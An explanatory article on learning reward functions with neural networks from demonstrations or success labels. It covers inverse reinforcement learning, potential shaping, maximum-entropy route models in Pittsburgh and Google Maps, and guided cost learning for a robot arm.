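# Learning reward functions with neural networks from demonstrations or class labels

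## Reward functions and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves at a task by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Some fields use a cost function instead, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the learner tries to minimise the total.

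In computer games, the score can serve as the reward function. Engineers who work on robots, dialogue or driving have no such score and often use a proxy instead (Stanford CS 224R, *Learning Rewards* lecture slides). Traditionally, they write the proxy themselves as a formula or a short program and tune it until the learner behaves as intended. They can instead train a neural network, called a reward network, on recorded examples of the task or on labels that mark whether an outcome was a success, and use its output in place of the formula. Researchers have built reward networks for a range of tasks, including driving routes, robot arms and the grading of mathematical reasoning.

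### States, actions, policies and rewards

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a real robot arm that holds a cloth above a box and has to drape it smoothly over the box. The state is the situation at one moment, which this robot observes only through a colour camera image of 84 by 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers. An action is a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network that takes the image as input and outputs either a movement or a probability for each possible movement.

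Researchers usually write such a problem down as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and action a, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The learner tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards along the way:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

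With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward from value. The value of a state is the return that the learner can expect from that state onwards. Swinging the cloth away from the box may earn no reward at the time but still lead to a state of high value, if the swing lets the far edge fall into place. The learner works out values from experience, but it has to be given the rewards, and these must convey everything people want from the robot.

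### Success that no sensor measures

The arm has exact readings of its joints and gripper position, but none of the cloth. The easiest reward to program is therefore the negative distance from the gripper to a target point. A policy maximizes this reward by moving the gripper in a straight line to the target, but no straight-line motion drapes a cloth. When Singh and colleagues tried this reward, the gripper reached the target but the cloth did not cover the box. A person can see this failure at once in the camera image, but to detect it, a program would have to turn 21,168 pixel values into a judgement about folds and edges.

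Describing the cloth by a few measured quantities is no easier. A rigid body can be described by a few numbers, such as its position and velocity. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a flexible robot may need an infinite-dimensional state, because every point along its body can shift separately. The points on a piece of cloth can also shift separately.

Engineers have several ways around this. They can add sensors made for the task. Singh and colleagues list earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track a poured liquid and accelerometers to detect whether a door had opened. But engineers must choose and fit these sensors anew for each task. Motion capture, which tracks objects with dedicated equipment, gives precise positions but works only in the room where the equipment is installed. A purpose-built vision system needs no sensor other than a camera, but people must design the perception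 software that learning from raw images was supposed to make unnecessary, and that software does not improve as the robot practises.

A reward function can be hard to write even when every quantity in it is measurable. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a hand-written reward for a car merging into congested freeway traffic. The car receives +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the nearest car near the junction, and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This rule leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and adding them means deciding how much speed matching is worth in metres of clearance. According to the survey, a rough reward is good enough in many domains. In others, designers go through much trial and error to balance conflicting aims.

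A person could also score everything the robot does, but they would have time to judge only a small fraction of the tens or even hundreds of thousands of states in a typical training run. A reward network has to generalise from that fraction to the rest.

### Demonstrations and success labels

The examples come in two main kinds. A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task, stored as a sequence of states and usually actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which shows how to do the task. A success label records only whether the task was done, usually as a yes or no attached to a state, an outcome or a single step. For example, a photograph of the box might be labelled "draped" or "not draped". People can also judge which of two outcomes is better, which is a third kind of supervision with its own methods and literature.

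Demonstrations carry more information than class labels but take more effort to make. To demonstrate draping, a person has to move the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely, and Singh and colleagues describe both as unintuitive for most people. The expert's body may also differ from the robot's, so that the robot cannot carry out the recorded actions. Labelling requires only the ability to recognise a good result, but the robot then has to discover by itself how to achieve one.

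A network learns from success labels as a binary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. It takes a state s and outputs a probability p that the state is a success. Each training example pairs a state with a label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms applies to each example. If the photograph shows a well-draped box (y = 1) and the network outputs p = 0.9, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If the network outputs 0.1 instead, the loss is about 2.3, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than mild doubt. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over all the labelled examples.

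The trained network is a success classifier, and the reward is computed from the probability p that it assigns to success. Singh and colleagues use log p, which helps early in training, when the robot is far from succeeding. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward from −4.6 to −2.3, the same increase as raising p from 0.1 to 1. The robot is therefore rewarded for early progress, provided that p rises gradually as it approaches the goal rather than jumping from near 0 to near 1 at the end.

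### Copying the expert or inferring the reward

Demonstrations, unlike class labels, can be used to train a policy without a reward function. Behaviour cloning does this by training the policy to copy the expert's actions. The network receives a recorded state and predicts an action, and the loss penalises predictions that differ from the expert's action. A common loss is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in state s. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no trial and error.

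The main weakness of behavioral cloning is what Gammelli and colleagues call covariate shift, where the states the policy meets in use differ from those in its training data. A small error takes the policy to a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it is a little more likely to err again, so the errors compound. One remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, and retrain on the enlarged data. This works well, but the expert has to keep providing actions throughout training.

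Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the reward function that the expert seems to be maximising, then trains a policy on it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference as learning how an expert acts versus learning why. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that must cross a city quickly, given only routes an expert drove. Cloning teaches the robot to turn right at a certain intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. An inferred reward might capture a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, which the robot can apply on any street.

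The inferred reward also still applies after some changes that make a copied policy fail. Arora and Doshi give the example of a change in how noisily the environment responds to actions, where the old policy may become useless but the goal stays the same. Inferring a reward takes more computation, however, because most inverse methods alternate between updating the reward and updating a policy to maximise it, so they perform reinforcement learning inside a larger loop.

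A robot experiment by Sharma, Ahmed, Ahmad and Finn (2023), summarised in the slides of Stanford CS 224R, provides some evidence that a learned reward can work better than imitation. A policy that directly imitated 50 demonstrations succeeded in 26% of trials. The researchers then trained a classifier using the final states of the same demonstrations as success examples, and used the classifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy succeeded in 62% of trials. It had also practised on its own, so the gap reflects the practice as well as the reward, though the policy could not have learned from that practice without a reward.

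### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because there are always many that fit the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind does not fix this. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. One of them is zero everywhere. It makes every policy equally good, including the expert's, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged.

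A subtler source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the new reward r′ has the same optimal policies as r. They wanted to help designers who add bonuses to guide a learner towards a distant goal, because badly chosen bonuses change what the learner ends up doing.

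Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on that proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example. A bicycle starts at A and has to pass B, C and D to reach a goal. Each move forward or back earns −1, except the move from D to the goal, which earns 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). To speed up learning, a designer might add a bonus of 3 for each forward move between A and D. Alternatively, she might assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to A, B, C and D, with 0 at the goal, and apply the formula. A forward move between A and D then earns −1 + 3 = 2, a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4, and the last move earns 100 − 9 = 91.

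| | Original reward | Flat bonus of 3 | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Last move, D to goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Total, straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| Total with one detour (forward, back) | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Total with ten detours | 77 | 116 | 77 |

Under the flat bonus, each detour adds a point, so the bicycle earns the most by riding back and forth forever. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted by Klassen, saw something very similar in practice. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. With potential shaping, a detour lowers the total by two points, as it did under the original reward, and the best action at every position stays the same. At B, moving forward leads to a total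 of 98 under the original reward and moving back leads to 96. After shaping, the totals are 95 and 93. Both have fallen by 3, the potential of B, so moving forward is still better by two points.

The general argument is short. Along any path the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

and each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, what remains after T steps is γ^T times the potential of the last state, minus Φ(s₀). The last-state term vanishes if the path ends in a state of zero potential, or if it runs on for ever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the policy has no influence over where it starts. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward can make some policy look best that is not, unless the designer knows more about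 the environment.

Shaping can change a reward without changing the best behaviour, which reassures a designer but is a nuisance to someone inferring the reward from behaviour. A cyclist who always rides straight to the goal fits both the original and the shaped column of the table, and no number of recorded rides will tell them apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that such ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone who only wants a policy for this bicycle and this road can use either column. For the same reason, Arora and Doshi advise against judging an inferred reward by how close its values are to the true ones. They prefer to train a policy on it and measure how far that policy falls short of the expert's under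 the true reward.

The zero reward fails that test because it gives the learner no reason to prefer the expert's behaviour to any other. Inverse methods therefore need another way to choose among the rewards that fit, such as an assumption about how often experts make poor choices. More varied data can also resolve the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows this for experts who maximise reward while keeping their choices somewhat random, when they demonstrate the same reward in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

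## Learning drivers' preferences from their routes in Google Maps

As people use a navigation app, it records the roads they take from an origin to a destination. These routes serve as demonstrations because they reflect drivers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and road surfaces, which nobody has written down as a formula. Negative travel time is the obvious reward to write by hand, but it describes drivers poorly. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) cites studies in which only 40% to 60% of travellers took the fastest route, even after allowing for congestion.

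Some of the other drivers have different preferences, and some make mistakes or follow habits. A method that infers a reward from their trips has to allow for both. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed the standard method, the maximum-entropy model, for taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Google later adapted it to most of the world's roads.

### The maximum-entropy model

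The model gives every route between two points a probability that rises with its total reward:

P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

R(route) is the sum of the rewards of the route's road segments. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R) over all routes between the same two points. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

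The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. They wanted a distribution over routes that matches the drivers on average, for example in miles of interstate and number of left turns. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows and adds no other preference among routes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists derive probabilities of the same form by assuming that each person picks the best option, but partly for reasons an observer can't see, so the choices look random.

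Suppose three routes, A, B and C, have rewards of −10, −11 and −12, and one driver takes route B. The formula gives the routes probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. The log-probability of this trip is R(B) − log Z. A small increase in R(B) raises the first term by the same amount, and a small increase in any route's reward raises log Z by that increase times the route's probability. So the gradient for a route's reward is 1 − p if the driver took the route and −p if not, where p is its probability under the model. The table shows the result of one step of size 1.

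| Route | Reward | Probability | Taken | Gradient | New reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | −10.67 | 0.36 |
| B | −11 | 0.24 | 1 | +0.76 | −10.24 | 0.55 |
| C | −12 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | −12.09 | 0.09 |

Route A's reward falls the most because the model gave that route the highest probability. If a hundred drivers had split 67, 24 and 9 among the three routes, the average gradient would have been almost zero and the rewards would have barely changed. Training therefore doesn't require every driver to choose the best route. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, looks for a reward function that scores the driven route above all the others. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this method has drawbacks when no single reward function can do so for every trip.

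The formula also removes some of the ambiguity in inferring rewards. A reward of zero everywhere now predicts that a third of drivers take each route, so the data can rule it out. The scale of the rewards also matters: doubling them to −20, −22 and −24 changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Potential shaping is still undetectable, but it is harmless here because it shifts the rewards of all routes between the same two points by the same amount.

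Real routes overlap, so the model assigns rewards to road segments rather than whole routes. The gradient for a segment is the number of times the driver used it minus the number expected under the model. Suppose routes A and B cross the same bridge. If the expected number of crossings is 0.91 and the driver crosses once, the bridge's reward rises by 0.09, while the reward for a side street found only on B rises by 0.76.

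In the Pittsburgh study, the reward of a segment was a weighted sum of its features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and the kind of turn leading out of it. The gradient for each weight is again a difference, here the driver's total for that feature minus the average total under the model. Suppose the three routes contain 4, 1 and 2 left turns. Their average, weighted by the model's probability for each route, is 3.09. The driver made one left turn, so the gradient for the left-turn weight is 1 − 3.09 = −2.09, and training lowers the reward for left turns.

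### Summing over every route

Z has three terms in the example. In a real road network the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, and nobody can list them. Ziebart and colleagues compute the sum recursively instead, working backwards from the destination. Z is 1 at the destination, and at every other junction it is

Z(junction) = Σ exp(reward of road) × Z(junction at its far end)

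with one term for each road leading out.

For example, a driver might reach a junction with two exits. One road leads straight to the destination and has a reward of −2. The other has a reward of −1 and leads to a fork, where two roads, each with a reward of −1, lead to the destination. All three routes therefore have a total reward of −2. At the fork, Z is e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ = 0.74. At the junction, Z is e⁻² for the direct road plus e⁻¹ × 0.74 for the road to the fork, or 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41. The direct road accounts for a third of this total, so the driver takes it with probability 1/3. The two routes through the fork also have a probability of 1/3 each.

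A forward pass then starts with probability 1 at the origin and spreads it along the roads in these proportions. Adding up the probability that reaches each segment gives the expected number of visits, which is all that is needed to compute the gradient. Both passes must run again after every change in the rewards, and they account for most of the method's computation.

Other researchers had used a model that needs less computation because it compares only the best route available after each turn. At the first junction, both exits lead to a best total of −2, so this model predicts that half the drivers take the direct road and a quarter take each of the other two routes, although all three are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw, because a route's probability then depends on how many side roads it passes.

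The sum can also diverge, because drivers can circle a block any number of times and so there are infinitely many routes. If two loops start and end at the same junction and each has a reward of −0.5, the routes with one more loop add 2 × e^−0.5 = 1.21 times as much to Z, and the total grows without limit. With a reward of −1 per loop, the factor is 0.74 and the total is finite, so negative rewards alone don't guarantee a finite sum. The recursion can't be used for a robot arm, whose positions vary continuously, so researchers estimate Z from sampled movements.

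For the Pittsburgh data, the researchers tracked 25 taxi drivers by GPS for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on 7,403 trips. To save time, they computed Z over only a smaller set of reasonably good routes. The route predicted with the learned reward shared at least 90% of its distance with the taxi's route on 53.0% of the test trips, compared with 43.1% for a travel-time estimate based on road speeds and 50.4% for the turn-by-turn model.

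### Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network

A weighted sum cannot express that a feature is good in one setting and bad in another. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network that takes the features of a state and outputs its reward. Ordinary supervised learning can't train such a network, because nobody knows the right reward for any state. The maximum-entropy gradient supplies the missing error signal:

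gradient for the weights = Σ (visits by the expert − expected visits) × (change in the state's reward per unit change in the weights)

with one term for each state. In each round of training, the network computes a reward for every state. The backward and forward passes turn these rewards into expected visits. The difference from the expert's visits then enters the network at its output, where the error of a supervised network would go, and backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, carries it back through the layers to the weights. A weighted sum is the same thing as a network with one layer, so the method of Ziebart and colleagues is a special case.

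Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial maps with simulated demonstrations. They knew the true reward, so they could measure regret, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best policy. In one map, Binaryworld, each cell is red or blue, and its features are the colours in the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of these features can't represent this reward. A network with two hidden layers of three units each reconstructed it accurately, even for colour patterns that never appeared in the demonstrations. The network clearly outperformed both a weighted sum and a Gaussian process, a more flexible statistical method.

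On Objectworld, an older and simpler test, the Gaussian process needed fewer demonstrations than the network, which caught up only as the number grew. The network also showed signs of overfitting when the researchers added irrelevant features. However, a navigation company is unlikely to be short of demonstrations.

### From Pittsburgh to the world

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, including Wulfmeier, used 110 million training trips and a road network with 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next segment. The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, surface condition and road type. The trips came from two weeks of anonymised navigation data, after the researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. An average car trip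 covered 9.7 km and about 100 segments. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still described the study as the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

At this size the network's features don't fit in a processor's fast memory, so the researchers split the world into regions. Each region has its own reward model, trained in parallel on the trips assigned to it. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all reasonable routes between the start and end of each trip. The researchers also merged segments that allow only one way forward and split up junctions with unusually many exits. These changes made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy.

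The backward and forward passes remained slow. Barnes and colleagues replaced them with a method they call Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, or RHIP, which treats drivers as probabilistic for the next H steps and assumes the shortest path after that, where "shortest" means highest in reward. It works as follows:

1. Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast and standard shortest-path search, finds the best total reward from every segment to the destination.
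2. Starting from these values, the method runs H steps of the backward recursion. Each step extends by one turn the stretch over which it sums all alternatives.
3. From each segment on the driver's route, it computes the expected visits if the driver's actual next turn comes first, and the expected visits if the policy picks that turn. The policy chooses at random for H steps, in the proportions from step 2, and then follows the best path to the destination.
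4. The difference between the two sets of visits goes back through the reward network as the gradient.

In the fork example, the method with H = 1 looks one turn ahead and gives the three equal routes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With H = 2, it also accounts for the fork and gives each route 1/3. The method becomes maximum margin planning at H = 0 and the maximum-entropy model as H approaches infinity.

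In the experiments, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy model. The researchers suggest that people may also plan this way, considering all the nearby options and only roughly estimating the rest. A finite H also avoids the infinite sums. The full model's loss had jumped suddenly when rewards came close to zero, because the penalty for loops can then become too small to keep Z from diverging.

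### Learned and hand-tuned rewards compared

Google already had a hand-written reward of predicted travel time plus manually tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The researchers compared it with three kinds of learned reward. The first was a weighted sum of features, and the second was a dense neural network with two small hidden layers. The third used no features and learned a separate number for every link in the graph (each permitted move from one segment to the next), with a penalty that held most of these numbers at zero. They also combined the dense network with the per-link numbers.

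Accuracy in the table is the share of trips on which the highest-reward route exactly matched the route the driver took. Training the worldwide model took 1.4 years of processor time, so most comparisons come from nine test cities, including Cairo, Kolkata, Manila, Nottingham and Orlando. All the learned rewards in the table were trained with RHIP.

| Reward | Parameters | Cars, test cities | Two-wheelers, test cities | Cars, worldwide |
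|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | – | .403 | .451 | .389 |
| Travel time plus penalties | – | .427 | .448 | .428 |
| Weighted sum | 3,900 | .455 | .494 | – |
| Dense network | 144,000 | .463 | .500 | – |
| One number per link | 360 million | .493 | .541 | – |
| Dense network plus one number per link | 360 million | .503 | .556 | .496 |

Barnes and colleagues report the relative gain as 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters. The two-wheeler figure comes from the test cities, since the two-wheeler data doesn't cover the whole world. Worldwide, the share of car trips that the system matched exactly rose about seven percentage points, from 42.8% to 49.6%, so about half still didn't match. Exact matching is a strict measure, because a single different turn counts as a failure. The overlap between predicted and driven routes, a more forgiving measure, rose from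 .691 to .721 worldwide.

Most of the gain came from the per-link numbers rather than the neural network. In the test cities, accuracy for cars rose by 7.6 points from the hand-tuned reward to the best learned one. The per-link numbers without the dense network gained 6.5 points, while the dense network alone gained 3.5, hardly more than the weighted sum's 2.8. The study is therefore stronger evidence for learning a correction for each road than for learning a flexible function of road features. Such corrections require data from a great many trips, and they provide no information about a road that has just opened.

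The dense network did greatly improve the predicted probabilities. For cars, adding it to the per-link numbers lowered the average negative log-likelihood of the driven routes (lower is better) from 26.7 to 2.9. Good probabilities matter for forecasting how many drivers will use a road, but they matter little for an app that shows only the best route.

The choice of planning method mattered much less than the form of the reward. With the combined reward, the full maximum-entropy model scored .501 for cars and RHIP scored .503. The researchers call the differences from the next-best method significant, but the p-values were .051 for cars and .122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of .05. Learned rewards also did not always improve on the hand-tuned one, which scored .427 for cars. With maximum margin planning, both the weighted sum and the dense network scored .424.

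The researchers initialised the weighted sum and the dense network to within 2% of the hand-tuned reward, then trained them further. The per-link numbers began at zero, as corrections. The result is best understood as how much trip data can improve a good hand-written reward. It is unknown how well a reward learned from scratch would do on the same data.

### A gate in Nottingham

The per-link numbers are easy to inspect, and the largest ones often mark mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's systems treated a road as private property because it had a large gate across it, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. Training therefore gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which made the direct route the preferred one. In Spokane, Washington, the map wrongly showed a stretch blocked by flexible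 posts as drivable, and training gave it a large negative reward.

Tuning the penalties would not have fixed either case, because the penalty for private roads was reasonable and the input was wrong. The corrections work, but they put facts about the world into a function that is supposed to represent preferences. Drivers use the gated road because it is open, not because they prefer it to other roads. If someone began locking the gate, Google Maps would keep sending traffic there until new trips changed the stored reward.

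In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue that closures and one-way rules belong in the description of the road network, and that the reward should only rank the routes that remain. A planner who wants to know how drivers would react to a new toll needs this separation, but a navigation app that only has to suggest a good route tomorrow can do without it.

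### One reward for every destination

Barnes and colleagues learned a reward instead of training a policy to copy drivers' turns directly, mainly because every trip has its own destination. The correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a policy has to specify a turn for each combination of segment and destination. In its simplest form, a table, the policy would need a separate set of entries for each of the 200 million possible destinations. A segment's reward is the same wherever the driver is heading, and the destination only determines where the trip ends and rewards stop accumulating. Ziebart and colleagues had already relied on this when they learned a single set of weights from thousands of trips to different places.

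The same property reduces the computation needed for each request. Google can compute the reward of every link once, store the results in a database and prepare shortcuts through the network in advance. When a user asks for a route, an ordinary graph search finds the one with the highest reward without running a neural network. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route, about 100 times for an average car trip.

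Training a model to re-rank the five or so routes that the existing system proposes would have taken fewer resources, but the researchers rejected this design because the route that drivers actually took is often not among them.

A learned reward that predicts routes to new destinations won't necessarily work in a new region. When Barnes and colleagues tested each regional model outside its own region, accuracy dropped, which suggests that tastes or road conditions differ locally. The per-link numbers can't transfer because each applies to only one road link. Tran and colleagues state that a learned reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than the peculiarities of a city, its congestion or its sensors. They cite Zhao and Liang (2023), who used a reward learned from Shanghai taxis to predict routes to destinations left out of training. That is good evidence of transfer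 to new destinations in the same city, but there is still little evidence for new cities or for the effects of actual tolls and closures.

### How far driven routes reveal preferences

The quality of a learned reward is limited by the quality of the trips it is learned from. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that even after careful filtering, their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. Drivers take wrong turns and stick to familiar roads. Tran and colleagues list six possible reasons for a detour around a toll road, all of which a sufficiently flexible reward function can encode as preferences: dislike of the toll, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, and congestion caused by others.

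The Google trips come from people using navigation, so many of them were following a route that Google had suggested. A model trained on such trips partly learns to imitate the system that suggested the routes. Tran and colleagues object that these routes may not reveal the preferences of the population. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning*, describe the same feedback loop at Amap, Alibaba's navigation app, where over 95% of users follow the top-ranked route.

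Navigation apps' suggestions probably only partly determine the routes people drive. In Amap's own tests, drivers deviated from the suggested route on more than a third of trips, so many seem to accept a suggestion and then leave it partway. Google's hand-tuned reward matched only 43% of driven routes, though part of the mismatch may be due to live traffic, which the study's fixed travel-time estimates left out.

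Zhao and colleagues define each preference by hand and train a neural network to choose routes that meet the definition, using estimates of travel time and of the chance that a driver will deviate. For example, they define "avoid congestion" as taking the least congested route whose time and distance stay within 1.2 times the minimum. In a three-day live test against a model trained to rank the driven route first, deviations fell from 36.1% to 35.3% in Beijing and from 38.9% to 38.2% in Shanghai, with almost unchanged travel times. The gain is small, and the estimate of deviations still comes from drivers who had seen Amap's suggestions, but the test shows that a hand-written objective can perform about as well as imitation when the recorded behaviour is suspect. For Google Maps, Barnes mentions improvements for users in live tests but gives no figures.

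Other recent work also learns rewards, but for different purposes. *GTG* (2025) uses the maximum-entropy method to learn road preferences for generating realistic artificial trips. Kim and colleagues aim to explain the choices of individual drivers, whereas Google's model treats all drivers in a region alike. Their network takes in characteristics of the driver, the trip and the current traffic, and outputs the penalty that this driver seems to attach to each road. The model assumes that the driver always takes the route with the lowest total penalty. Because this choice involves no randomness, the model doesn't need a partition function.

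This makes training difficult, because a small change in costs usually leaves the cheapest route unchanged and otherwise switches it abruptly, so there is no useful gradient. Kim and colleagues obtain an approximate gradient by running the shortest-path search repeatedly. Multiplying all the costs by the same positive number doesn't change the cheapest route, so they fix the scale by adding a penalty to the loss that keeps the learned costs close to average travel times. In their tests on real vehicle trajectories, the personalised costs reproduced drivers' routes better than the standard route-choice models.

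## Learning a robot's cost function from hand-guided demonstrations

A robot arm has far too many states for the backward recursion used on road networks. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained an arm to place a plate in a dish rack. They described the arm's state with 32 numbers for the joint angles, the gripper's position and the velocities of both. Dividing the range of each number into only ten steps would produce 10³² states. The plate's motion when it touches the rack is also unknown in advance.

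Their method, guided cost learning, keeps the maximum-entropy model, written with costs instead of rewards, but estimates the partition function Z from motions that the robot has tried:

P(motion) = exp(−c(motion)) / Z

Each motion lasts five seconds and is divided into 100 time steps. Its cost, c(motion), is the sum of the costs a neural network assigns to the steps. Earlier methods for robots mostly relied on features that people designed for each task. For example, the features in a method for table tennis included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Finn and colleagues' network receives only the position and velocity of the gripper relative to the target, plus camera information in one task.

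### Estimating the partition function from samples

Importance sampling estimates a large sum from a few of its terms. The computer draws terms at random, divides each by the probability of drawing it, and averages the results. The division corrects for some terms being more likely to be drawn than others.

Suppose an arm had only 1,000 possible motions: 10 careful ones with a cost of 1 and 990 clumsy ones with a cost of 6. The exact sum is

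Z = 10e⁻¹ + 990e⁻⁶ = 3.68 + 2.45 = 6.13

If the robot tries 20 motions at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them is careful, and the estimate is 2.5. If exactly one is careful, the estimate is 20.7. If the robot instead picks a careful motion half the time, each careful motion contributes 7.4 to the average and each clumsy one 4.9, so the estimate always lies between these values. If it picks a careful motion 60% of the time, every sample contributes 6.13. Careful motions also make up 60% of Z, so the best sampler picks each motion with the probability that the model gives it.

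That sampler depends on the cost function, which is unknown at the start. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) used a fixed sampling policy instead. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, ten demonstrations and some uniformly random driving were enough to learn a reward close to the expert's. The learned reward was a weighted sum of three features, including one for the finish line and one for leaving the track. But an arm with seven joints that moves at random will almost never put a plate in a rack, so a fixed random sampler would miss nearly all the useful motions.

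The loss in guided cost learning is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations, with the estimate in place of Z:

loss = average of c over the demonstrations + log(average of exp(−c) / q over the samples)

Here q is the probability density with which the sampler produces a motion. The gradient for the network's weights is

gradient = (1/N) Σ ∂c(demonstration) − Σ (w / W) ∂c(sample)

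where N is the number of demonstrations and ∂c is the change in a motion's cost per unit change in the network's weights. Each sample has an importance weight w = exp(−c) / q, and W is the sum of these weights. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, especially those with large importance weights. The two terms correspond to the actual and expected visits in the road network.

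Suppose the robot has tried three motions with costs of 2, 3 and 5. If the sampler was equally likely to produce each of them, the lowest-cost motion has 71% of the total weight, and training raises its cost the most. If the sampler was three times as likely to produce that motion as either of the others, its share falls to 44%. Without this correction, a motion would count too heavily just because the robot tries it often.

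### Using the policy as the sampler

Finn and colleagues get close to the ideal sampler by using the policy that the robot is learning. As the policy improves, it produces more of the low-cost motions that dominate Z. The estimate of Z then improves, and with it the cost function. On the real robot, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The computer fits an initial controller to the demonstrations, which makes the arm roughly follow their average path.
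2. The robot carries out a few motions with the current controller, and the computer adds them to all the earlier samples.
3. The cost network trains on small batches of demonstrations and samples, using the gradient above.
4. From the newest motions, the computer fits a linear approximation of how the arm responds at each time step. It then calculates a controller with a lower cost under the current cost function, but limits how far the new controller can depart from the old one.
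5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the result is both a cost function and a controller.

Guided cost learning is practical on a physical robot because it improves the policy only once between cost updates, instead of finding the best policy anew each time. The limit in step 4 also keeps the policy from adapting too closely to the poor cost functions of the first few rounds.

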